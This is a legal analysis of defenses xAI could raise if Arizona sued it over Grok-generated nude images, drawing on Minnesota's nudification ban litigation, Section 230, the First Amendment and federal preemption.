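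Arizona's original 2014 law on nude images was too broad. Booksellers, publishers and others sued, and the state agreed not to enforce it. In 2016, legislators replaced it with a version that requires an intent to harm the person pictured. That requirement makes the law, § 13-1425, very hard to use against xAI but easier to defend in court. If legislators removed the requirement to reach AI companies, they could expect another lawsuit.

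The First Amendment protects advertising less than other speech, and it doesn't protect misleading advertising. A state can punish a company for falsely saying that it has blocked nudification without restricting any images. xAI might argue that its rules about acceptable content express its opinions. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit sided with X on a related point, against a California law that required social networks to report how they moderate hate speech and other contentious material. But that ruling was about a law that forced companies to speak, and it didn't give them a right to make false factual claims to customers.

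Free speech becomes a more serious defense if a state calls Grok's design unfair and asks a court to order changes, because the order would limit what Grok can make. Courts have barely begun to decide whether AI output counts as speech. In a 2025 case over the chatbot company Character.AI, Judge Anne Conway wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", Futurism reported (LLMs, or large language models, are the type of AI behind chatbots). She ruled early in the case, and another company might explain it better. Pictures may also be easier to defend as expression than a chatbot's side of a conversation, particularly when the user has a political or artistic purpose.

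### The executive order on state AI laws

Preemption is the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to replace the states' differing AI laws with a single national policy. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. States with burdensome laws could lose some federal broadband money.

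The order asked White House advisers to draft a bill that would preempt conflicting state laws, but said the bill should not preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety. That exception applies only to the proposed bill, so it doesn't stop the task force from challenging a child-safety law. It also doesn't mention sexual deepfakes of adults, though most of the people in Grok's pictures were adults.

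An executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself, so xAI needs an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation to support a preemption defense. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year pause on enforcing state AI laws. Congress did not appear to have passed a general preemption law by early December 2026.

xAI could still look for a conflict with the Take It Down Act. That seems a weak argument, because a company can remove pictures on request, as the federal law requires, and also refuse to make them. Section 230 is the strongest preemption argument available to xAI, since it expressly overrides inconsistent state laws.

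### Minnesota's ban on nudification technology

Minnesota's ban on "nudifying" technology is the most direct test of how far a state can go. Lawmakers approved it by 197 votes to 1, and it took effect on August 1, 2026. It applies to website operators and software developers who let people use the technology. The law defines "nudify" as altering or generating an image so that it shows an "intimate part" of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the body part belongs to that person. A company can face a penalty of $500,000 for each unlawful use, and victims can sue (MPR News, 2026).

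Minnesota's law removes most of the obstacles a prosecutor would face under Arizona's § 13-1425. According to xAI, Minnesota doesn't have to show that the company knew about the picture, that anyone shared it or that the person in it objected. Minnesota's lawyers say the ban applies when AI alters a photo of a fully clothed person to show them in a Speedo, which would not count as nudity in Arizona.

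xAI sued on July 27. It calls the ban "vastly overinclusive" because it covers "non-sexual, consensual, and non-disseminated speech", in the words of its complaint, quoted by Columbia Gorge News. People who dislike the company have made similar criticisms. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), which is unsympathetic to both Musk and nudification apps, says the law is not narrowly tailored.

Minnesota's brief of August 14 answers on several levels:

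- **The right to sue.** xAI says that it bans users from nudifying people, so its interests are opposed to those of the users whose speech it wants to defend.
- **Speech.** The law regulates a tool's function, not anything that xAI has to express.
- **Other ways to make the picture.** An adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one, and a satirist can use Photoshop.
- **The need for a ban.** Laws that punish distribution come too late, because the harm begins when the software makes the picture.

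The last point is persuasive for Grok, which could post a result within seconds. The brief is less convincing on satire. xAI gave the example of a male politician shown as a shirtless strongman. Minnesota says that an artist could legally make this picture without automatic tools, but also that the ban exempts all parody because nobody would believe the picture. If parody is exempt, the artist shouldn't have to avoid automatic tools. A realistic picture of a shirtless politician could also be both believable and satirical.

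Minnesota's argument about speech could weaken other states' cases. To show that xAI isn't expressing anything, Minnesota's lawyers wrote that "Facilitating content generation by users is all that Grok Imagine does". They supported this by quoting a Ninth Circuit decision that gave a website Section 230 protection. Arizona, Virginia or Oregon would want to prove instead that Grok creates the pictures. xAI can quote Minnesota's brief against them, although it doesn't bind them.

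xAI has a similar problem. The more it presents Grok's pictures as its own speech, the more it looks like their creator under Section 230. It can avoid this by defending its users' speech, but then it has to explain how it can represent people whose conduct it bans.

AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page that tracks the case, lists the First Amendment as xAI's only legal theory. X had cited Section 230 as well when it challenged Minnesota's law on election deepfakes in April 2025, according to The Star's *Musk's X sues to block Minnesota 'deepfake' law over free speech concerns* (2025). The difference may be because X's users post election deepfakes, whereas the nudification ban concerns what xAI's own software can do.

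### What the courts did with Minnesota's ban

Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on July 31 and again on September 4. He said a company facing irreparable harm would not have waited nearly three months to sue. He also found that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). He called the constitutional issues complex and left them for later (MPR News, 2026). A few days later, he also declined to suspend the law during xAI's appeal (Miller, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, 2026).

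On October 2, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit suspended Minnesota's AI nudification ban while xAI appeals. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). In February, the same court had upheld a refusal to block Minnesota's election-deepfake law because a state legislator had waited 16 months to ask (Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026)). Perhaps the judges considered xAI's three-month delay acceptable.

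The order is a success for xAI, and it suggests that the judges took at least some of the company's argument seriously. But they may have been worried about the coverage of swimwear, the lack of an exception for consent, the size of the penalties or something else. A state that wanted to write a law less open to challenge couldn't tell from the order what to change. No decision on the appeal had been reported by early December, and a decision would not bind courts in Arizona, which is in a different circuit.

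The Justice Department had supported xAI in an August filing, arguing that Minnesota's law went further than federal restrictions and warning about a patchwork of state rules. The department didn't explicitly ask the judge to block the law, according to Gil (2026), in *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI’s Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban*. A state law can go further than federal law without conflicting with it, and the filing doesn't substitute for the missing federal statute.

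The case has also produced facts that other states can use. xAI told the appeals court that Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against sexualized images of real people (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)), a specific claim that states can test. In its complaint, the company said that in 2026 it had suspended more than 50,000 accounts and made more than 70,000 reports, which led to at least 244 arrests. xAI meant these figures to show that it enforces its rules, while Minnesota cites them as a measure of how much illegal material people try to make with Grok, and both uses are fair.

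xAI also acknowledged that it can switch off image editing selectively, according to Minnesota's brief. It had in fact changed Grok for users in Minnesota before the September ruling, as Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reported. It would therefore have trouble telling an Arizona judge that an order for one state would force it to redesign Grok for the whole country.

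### The suit against Colorado

In April 2026 xAI sued Colorado over a 2024 law meant to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions on matters such as loans, jobs and school admissions. The company said the law would impose "onerous, nationwide requirements" that violated its constitutional rights (Woodruff, *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law*, 2026). On April 27 a federal judge barred Colorado from enforcing the law for violations that occur up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction (NTD, *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado's New AI Law*, 2026). The order did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

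Colorado's consumer-protection law created new duties specifically for AI, whereas Arizona's Consumer Fraud Act has prohibited deception by businesses of every kind since 1967. xAI could hardly argue that Arizona wrote the act to control chatbots, and the act would be harder to challenge in the way the company did in Colorado and Minnesota. xAI would more likely raise its defenses in response to a lawsuit from Mayes.

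### The defenses in an Arizona case

Mayes would face different defenses in a consumer-fraud case than in a criminal one. The table applies to cases brought under Arizona's current laws.

| Defense | Consumer-fraud case | Criminal case |
|---|---|---|
| Section 230 | Weak against a specific false statement; a serious obstacle to an unfair-design claim if users count as the creators | Available for state crimes; weaker for xAI than for X Corp. |
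| Free speech | Very weak against misleading advertising; stronger against an order to redesign Grok | Weak for altered photos of real children; stronger for invented ones |
| Preemption by other federal law | Weak without a new act of Congress | Weak for the same reason |

Section 230 does not protect companies from federal criminal charges, but it can protect them from state charges, apart from those for some sex-trafficking offenses. If Arizona charged xAI with sexual exploitation of a minor, the company could argue that its user created the picture, and the state would have to show that Grok's contribution made xAI a creator too. Federal prosecutors could bring a similar case without having to overcome that defense.

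In a criminal case, the First Amendment also requires some proof of what the defendant knew. Arizona legislators therefore couldn't solve the problem of proving what xAI knew by making the company automatically guilty of every illegal picture Grok produces. They would have more freedom with a civil law, although xAI is challenging Minnesota's civil ban partly because it doesn't require proof of knowledge.

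In a consumer-fraud case, Mayes could choose her claims to avoid the strongest defenses. A narrow complaint about X's January assurances would probably survive Section 230 and the First Amendment, but it would leave out most of the victims. The unfairness claim fits their injuries much better, but it depends on whether a court accepts that Grok, not just the user, made the picture.

xAI would probably raise these defenses in a motion to dismiss, before it had to hand over much evidence. If it won, the state could lose its chance to get the company's records through the lawsuit. Mayes can reduce that risk by demanding the records during her investigation, while she still has no complaint for a judge to dismiss.
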